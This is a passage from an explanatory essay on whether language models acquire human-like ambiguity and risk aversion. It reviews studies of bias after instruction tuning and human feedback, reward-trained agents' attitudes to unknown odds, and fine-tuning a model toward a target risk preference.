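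The second pair offers the same prizes as the first, with each chance of winning divided by four, so an agent that maximises expected utility makes the same choice in both, however much it dislikes risk. People tend to choose the sure $3,000 in the first pair and the chance of $4,000 in the second. The bias score is the share of $3,000 choices when that option is certain minus the share when it isn't. A score of 1 means the human pattern is at its strongest, and 0 means there is no bias.

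| Model family | Base model | After instruction tuning | After training on human feedback as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| T5 (11 billion parameters) | 0.09 | 0.17 | |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.29 | |

All the rises were statistically significant except T5's. Belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument as valid because its conclusion is plausible, also increased, from at most 0.05 in the base models to between 0.19 and 0.65 in the tuned ones. Results were mixed for the third bias, in which a clearly inferior product makes a similar one look better.

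We would expect the large jump in the GPT-3 row if human feedback strengthened the bias. But OpenAI didn't publish exactly how these models differ, so something else may have caused the jump.

Low scores for base models can also be misleading. A base model that doesn't treat the prompt as a choice will answer both versions in much the same way, and so appear unbiased. The GPT-3 base model picked the last option almost every time in the product test. Itzhak and colleagues therefore first showed the models a few unrelated choices, such as one between a white and a black shirt, to demonstrate the format. Most of the base models still scored low, but Mistral's score for the certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the tuned version's score without examples. In Mistral, at least, the bias seems to have existed before tuning.

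### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), three of the same four researchers, later tried to separate the two stages directly in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the instruction dataset normally used with each, then trained each model on each dataset separately. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. They tested the resulting twelve models for 32 biases, including the certainty effect and loss aversion but not ambiguity aversion.

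Models trained on the same instruction data should resemble each other if the biases come from that data, while models with the same base should resemble each other if the biases come from pretraining. The researchers treated each model's scores as a point and measured how well the points formed groups.

| Grouping | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
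|---|---|---|---|
| Same base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Same instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when each model is closer to its own group than to the other. Grouping by base model gives the highest score, so Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases. Six models that others had made from Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

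The effect is real but modest. Models with the same base were only about 11% closer to each other than to the rest, compared with 4% for models with the same instruction data. Individual biases also varied a lot by chance. With the same base model and data, three different seeds gave OLMo scores of −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status-quo bias, and −0.15, −0.02 and 0.16 for the certainty effect. So although pretraining shapes the overall pattern, we can't infer from that where any one bias came from.

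The two studies are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest, because pretraining could give a model a disposition that shows only after instruction tuning has taught it to answer questions. The later study also found that tuning doesn't always make a model more human-like. For example, the original instruction-tuned OLMo scored −0.13 for the certainty effect, while its base model scored 0.00.

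Another problem with applying the later study to ambiguity aversion is that its method only detects differences between models. If every base model had learned from human text to pick the known urn, all their scores would shift equally and the distances between them would stay the same. The same would be true if every set of instruction data taught the preference. Since most of the tested models pick the known urn almost every time, swapping the data might reveal very little about why.

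Following one model through its training would be more useful. Some developers, including OLMo's, publish enough data and detail for outsiders to do this. A researcher could run the stepwise urn test proposed earlier on the base model, after the demonstrations, and after the ratings. The measure A, which is zero for any agent with a single probability for red, would show when the model starts to accept a lower chance of winning in exchange for known odds. How often it chooses the known urn at equal odds would show when it starts breaking ties consistently. The base model would need a few unrelated examples first, as Mistral did, and each later stage would need several seeds. Running an urn version and a disguised version at every stage would test all four explanations at once.

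### Do newer models become more human?

If training on human feedback passes on human attitudes, successive models from one company might become steadily more like people. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "human-like evolution" hypothesis. The researchers tested it by running 30 sessions each with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and comparing the results with those of 747 people.

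In each session, the models made 90 choices between a sure number of points and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. All the odds were known, so the study concerns risk, not ambiguity. The models also had to rate their happiness every two or three rounds.

The later models gambled more often. GPT-4.1 gambled about as often as people did. Its rate was also close to that of an agent that maximises average points, which would gamble in 55% of rounds. But GPT-4.1 reached that rate by giving losses less weight than people do. The researchers estimated how heavily each model weighed losses compared with equal gains, and the figure fell from 2.72 for GPT-3.5 to 0.57 for GPT-4.1. The figure for people was in the middle, close to those for GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

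Two gambles from the task illustrate these numbers, assuming that the value of points is proportional to their number. GPT-3.5 would turn down an even chance of winning 40 points or losing 20, although the gamble gains 10 points on average. GPT-4.1 would accept an even chance of winning 40 or losing 54, although that gamble loses 7 on average. GPT-4.1's choices were also more consistent than people's.

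Wang and colleagues therefore find only partial support for their hypothesis. They first suggest that human feedback makes models more human-like, and later that raters reward mathematically sound answers, which would make models less human-like. Both could be true of different choices, but then the hypothesis is too flexible to predict which human attitudes a model will pick up. The four models also differ in much more than their post-training.

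The same uncertainty applies to the urns. A rater who knows some probability theory might reward a model for saying that the two urns are equally good, while another might reward it for choosing the known urn because that seems sensibly cautious. An easy way to find out would be to ask raters to judge pairs of urn answers, with the known urn's chance of winning set at 50%, 47% and 45%. If they stopped favouring the known urn at 47% but the model still chose it at 40%, their ratings of urn answers couldn't fully explain the model's preference.

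### Training for reward

An agent that learns from the results of its choices, instead of from human opinions, has no reason to copy ambiguity aversion. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) explain why for meta-training, in which an agent with a memory practises on a huge number of tasks. A program draws each task at random from a fixed distribution, and the agent isn't told which task it has. Training adjusts the agent to get as much reward as possible on average.

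Let θ stand for the hidden details of a task, such as the mix of balls in an urn, and p(θ) for how often the program draws them. The average reward for an action a is

V(a) = Σ p(θ) · E[reward from a, given θ]

This is expected utility with a single prior, which is set by how the program chooses tasks. An agent that maximises V is neutral about ambiguity because it behaves exactly as if it held that prior and updated it by Bayes' rule, even if it doesn't represent probabilities internally.

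Suppose the program fills each unknown urn with a random number of red balls from 0 to 100, and rewards the agent for drawing red. Agents that choose the unknown urn win half the time. If the known urn gives a 45% chance of red, an agent that prefers it wins less often. Training then pushes the agent towards the unknown urn, even though the agent doesn't know how many red balls any particular unknown urn holds.

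This pressure disappears when the known urn offers exactly 50%. Both choices then earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour either one and the agent can keep whatever habit it started with. Training for reward can therefore remove an aversion to unknown odds where it lowers reward, but leave a preference for known odds when the choices are tied. That may be part of why the reasoning models Tak and colleagues tested compared gambles well but still took the known urn. A simpler reason is that typical maths problems and programming tasks don't require the model to choose between known and unknown odds.

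Reward training can even make a neutral agent look ambiguity seeking. Suppose the agent will make two bets on red, and after the first it can switch urns. If it tries the unknown urn and wins, the chance of winning there again is two thirds. If it loses, it can go back to the known urn. With k as the known urn's chance, starting with the unknown urn yields

1/2 + 1/2 · 2/3 + 1/2 · k

wins on average, compared with 2k for staying with the known urn. The unknown urn is the better start whenever k is below about 56%. A researcher who saw only the first choice might think the agent liked ambiguity, when in fact it was collecting information.

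Real training only approximates this ideal. In a related experiment on risk, Grau-Moya and colleagues found that agents trained without any modification were close to risk-neutral, but not completely. They suspect that imperfections in the learning method caused the difference.

The accuracy of the prior also depends on the choice of tasks. If unknown urns in training contain 40% red balls on average, the agent will learn to avoid them and will keep avoiding them elsewhere, whatever the average is there. Someone who tests it on urns with an even mix may mistake this for ambiguity aversion.

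### Training an agent to be wary

Grau-Moya and colleagues wanted agents that could respond differently to unfamiliar situations, so they changed the training. In their task, the agent sees the contents of two urns, each holding ten marbles, and picks one urn. The program then draws a marble from that urn. The reward is 1 for green, 0 for white and −1 for red.

The researchers first trained a group of separate agents, 20 in the main urn experiment, on urns with only these three colours. Training on the same tasks brought the agents' estimates of what such urns were worth into agreement. But each agent had started from different random settings, so their estimates differed for an urn with marbles of a new colour, and the amount of difference shows how unfamiliar an urn is.

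The researchers then trained another agent to make the final choice, showing it only the average and spread of the group's valuations. Some urns now also held blue marbles, which the group had never seen. These were worth −1 in some runs and 0, 1 or 2 in others, so the final agent could learn whether disagreement usually led to losses or gains.

For the test, the researchers replaced the blue marbles with yellow ones, which were new to everyone. One urn held only white marbles, so it was certain to pay nothing. An agent that had lost money on blue marbles chose this safe urn more often as the number of yellow marbles in the other urn rose, while one that had earned well from blue marbles chose it less often.

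The method depends on limiting what the final agent can see. If it could see the marbles themselves, it might learn a rule about blue marbles that doesn't cover yellow ones.

Grau-Moya's group repeated the experiment in a small simulated room, where agents walked around collecting marbles. At the test, some marbles were grey, which was also a new colour to the agents. Agents with bad experiences of novelty left more grey marbles behind. They also collected slightly fewer green marbles, because avoiding the grey ones made the green ones harder to collect.

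These agents are clearly wary of the unfamiliar, but it is less clear whether they are averse to ambiguity in Ellsberg's sense. An agent that has lost money on one new colour has some reason to expect losses from the next, and an ambiguity-neutral agent with a single prior might expect them too. The researchers could separate the two explanations by also letting the agent bet *against* the yellow marbles, so that it gains when they turn out to be costly. An agent that merely expected yellow marbles to be bad would take this bet, while an ambiguity-averse agent would avoid both bets.

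This is attractive to a developer because the response depends on experience. An AI system could learn when to be cautious from training tasks in which unknown odds only sometimes hide a trap. The tasks would have to include clues about when a trap is present, or the system would learn only a general suspicion of unknown odds. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that the final agent could also learn a fallback for unfamiliar situations. For an AI adviser, this might be to stop and ask.

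### Putting the attitude in writing

A developer can also describe the attitude toward ambiguity in a document that sets out how a model should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. The wording matters because instructions that sound equally cautious can lead a model to choose differently among Ellsberg's bets.

An instruction in such a document to accept a somewhat worse average result in return for less variance would be about risk, not ambiguity. A single bet with an estimated 50% chance of winning 100 dollars has the same variance whether or not the odds are known, so the instruction would give a model no reason to prefer the urn with known odds.

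It does make a difference when many bets depend on the same unknown odds, as they would if all of the purchasing agent's unfamiliar options relied on one supplier. A model that followed the instruction would then give up some expected winnings to get known odds, even if it had no aversion to ambiguity.

An instruction to be careful in unfamiliar situations is vaguer. A model could follow it by choosing whichever option comes with a definite number. In the two-bridge example, that would mean trusting an engineer's model that ignores floods, which isn't careful. It could also check the number, look for more evidence, or ask the user before doing something that can't be undone. A model that is neutral about unknown odds could do any of these three things.

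A developer who wants a particular attitude should therefore say how much the model may give up for it. The developer can test an instruction such as "Give up no more than three percentage points of estimated success to get known odds." A model that followed it would have matching probabilities of at least 47% in Ellsberg's two-urn problem, so A would be at most 6 points. The developer could report the result in the model's system card, the document that describes a new model and its tests.

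### Setting an attitude by fine-tuning

Instructions may not set the preference precisely enough, especially if a model already has a strong tendency. Buchanan and Foster (2026) show in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that a developer can train a chosen attitude to risk directly into a model. They asked twelve models to choose between pairs of investment portfolios, giving the average return μ and the standard deviation σ of each. Each model had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

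They summarised each model's attitude with the formula

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where a larger β means more risk aversion. All twelve models were risk averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. None of this involves ambiguity, since the models knew the figures for both portfolios.

In one of their checks, the two portfolios were identical, yet nine of the twelve models put more than 95% of the probability on one position, on average. These models never ranked a clearly worse portfolio above a better one. So a near-unanimous choice between equally good options can come merely from their order, which supports the earlier warning about reading a strong preference into the urn results.

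Buchanan and Foster then trained the smallest Llama 3.1 model towards two targets, a β of 0.0001, which is almost risk neutral, and one of 0.0045. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated how strongly an agent with the target β should favour one over the other:

target log odds of A over B = κ(V(A) − V(B))

The number κ sets how decisive the choices are. Training reduced the squared difference between the model's log odds and the target log odds. The researchers then measured β again on pairs left out of training.

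Suppose one portfolio returns 6% on average with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 9% with a standard deviation of 30%. The last column shows the choices their estimates imply.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Measured β | Measured κ | Chance of choosing the riskier portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.009 | 0.039 | 45% |
| Target β of 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 1.001 | 95% |
| Target β of 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.719 | 35% |

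The original model has the highest β but picks the riskier portfolio more often than the version in the bottom row does, because its choices are so inconsistent that they barely reflect its attitude. Fine-tuning changed both the model's preference and how consistently it acted on that preference.

Buchanan and Foster write that both targets fall within the 95% confidence intervals of their results, but the standard errors they report put both just outside. The results miss the smaller target by about 13% and the larger by about 1%, which would rarely change a choice.

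As a useful side effect, fine-tuning almost stopped the model from favouring one position when the portfolios were identical. However, in the version with the larger β, adding a clearly inferior third portfolio affected the choice between the other two more than it had before fine-tuning. Both target levels of risk aversion were below the model's original level, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method works as well for making a model more cautious.

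### What the equivalent for ambiguity would need

The same method could set a matching probability. Suppose a developer has decided that an adviser should share the attitude of Clara, the client who finds the unknown urn exactly as good as a known 42% chance. With k as the known urn's chance of winning in percent, the target could be

log odds of choosing the known urn = 0.5 × (k − 42)

The trained model would choose the known urn about 82% of the time when that urn's chance of winning is 45%, half the time when it is 42%, and 27% of the time when it is 40%. The developer would use the same target whether the winning colour is red or black, so A would be 16 points. Since both urns offer the same prize, the training wouldn't depend on the model's attitude to risk.

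Replacing 42 with 50 gives a neutral model, with an even split as the target at equal odds. This would remove the tie-break in favour of known odds, which training for reward does not change.

One target is not enough, because the model might learn to subtract eight points whenever the word "unknown" appears. The training problems should vary in how much information they give about the odds. Under alpha-maxmin, an agent that puts a weight of 0.7 on the worst case treats a probability between 30% and 70% as 42%, one between 40% and 60% as 46%, and one between 10% and 50% as 22%. A developer could train on some ranges and test on others to find out whether the model has learned the general attitude or only memorized the examples. A developer who instead wanted the model to copy a typical person would need separate targets for unlikely gains and for losses.

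The test problems should come from new settings, such as choices among suppliers, treatments or the invented components suggested earlier. Some should include an opponent who can change the odds. A model that has learned to discount every unknown chance by a fixed amount would discount too little when an opponent controls the odds and too much when an ally does.

Training could also distort the probabilities the model reports. The easiest way for a model to learn to value a bet on the unknown urn at 42% may be to estimate that 42% of the balls are winning ones. The developer could check for this by asking the trained model for the probabilities of red and black, which should still be 50% each even though the model values a bet on either at 42%. If the model gives 42% for the winning colour, whichever colour that is, its advice to Clara will misstate her chances, and she will have no way of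 knowing how much she is giving up by being cautious.

The attitude also has to hold when the model reasons before choosing. Buchanan and Foster measured choices made in a single step, which leaves open whether the same preference holds over longer deliberation. A model trained to value the unknown urn at 42% might write out the calculation, reach a best estimate of 50% and choose accordingly. A neutral model might instead cite Ellsberg's paradox in its reasoning and choose the known urn. The developer should therefore repeat the tests with reasoning switched on, and with the kind of long task in which the model will make decisions.
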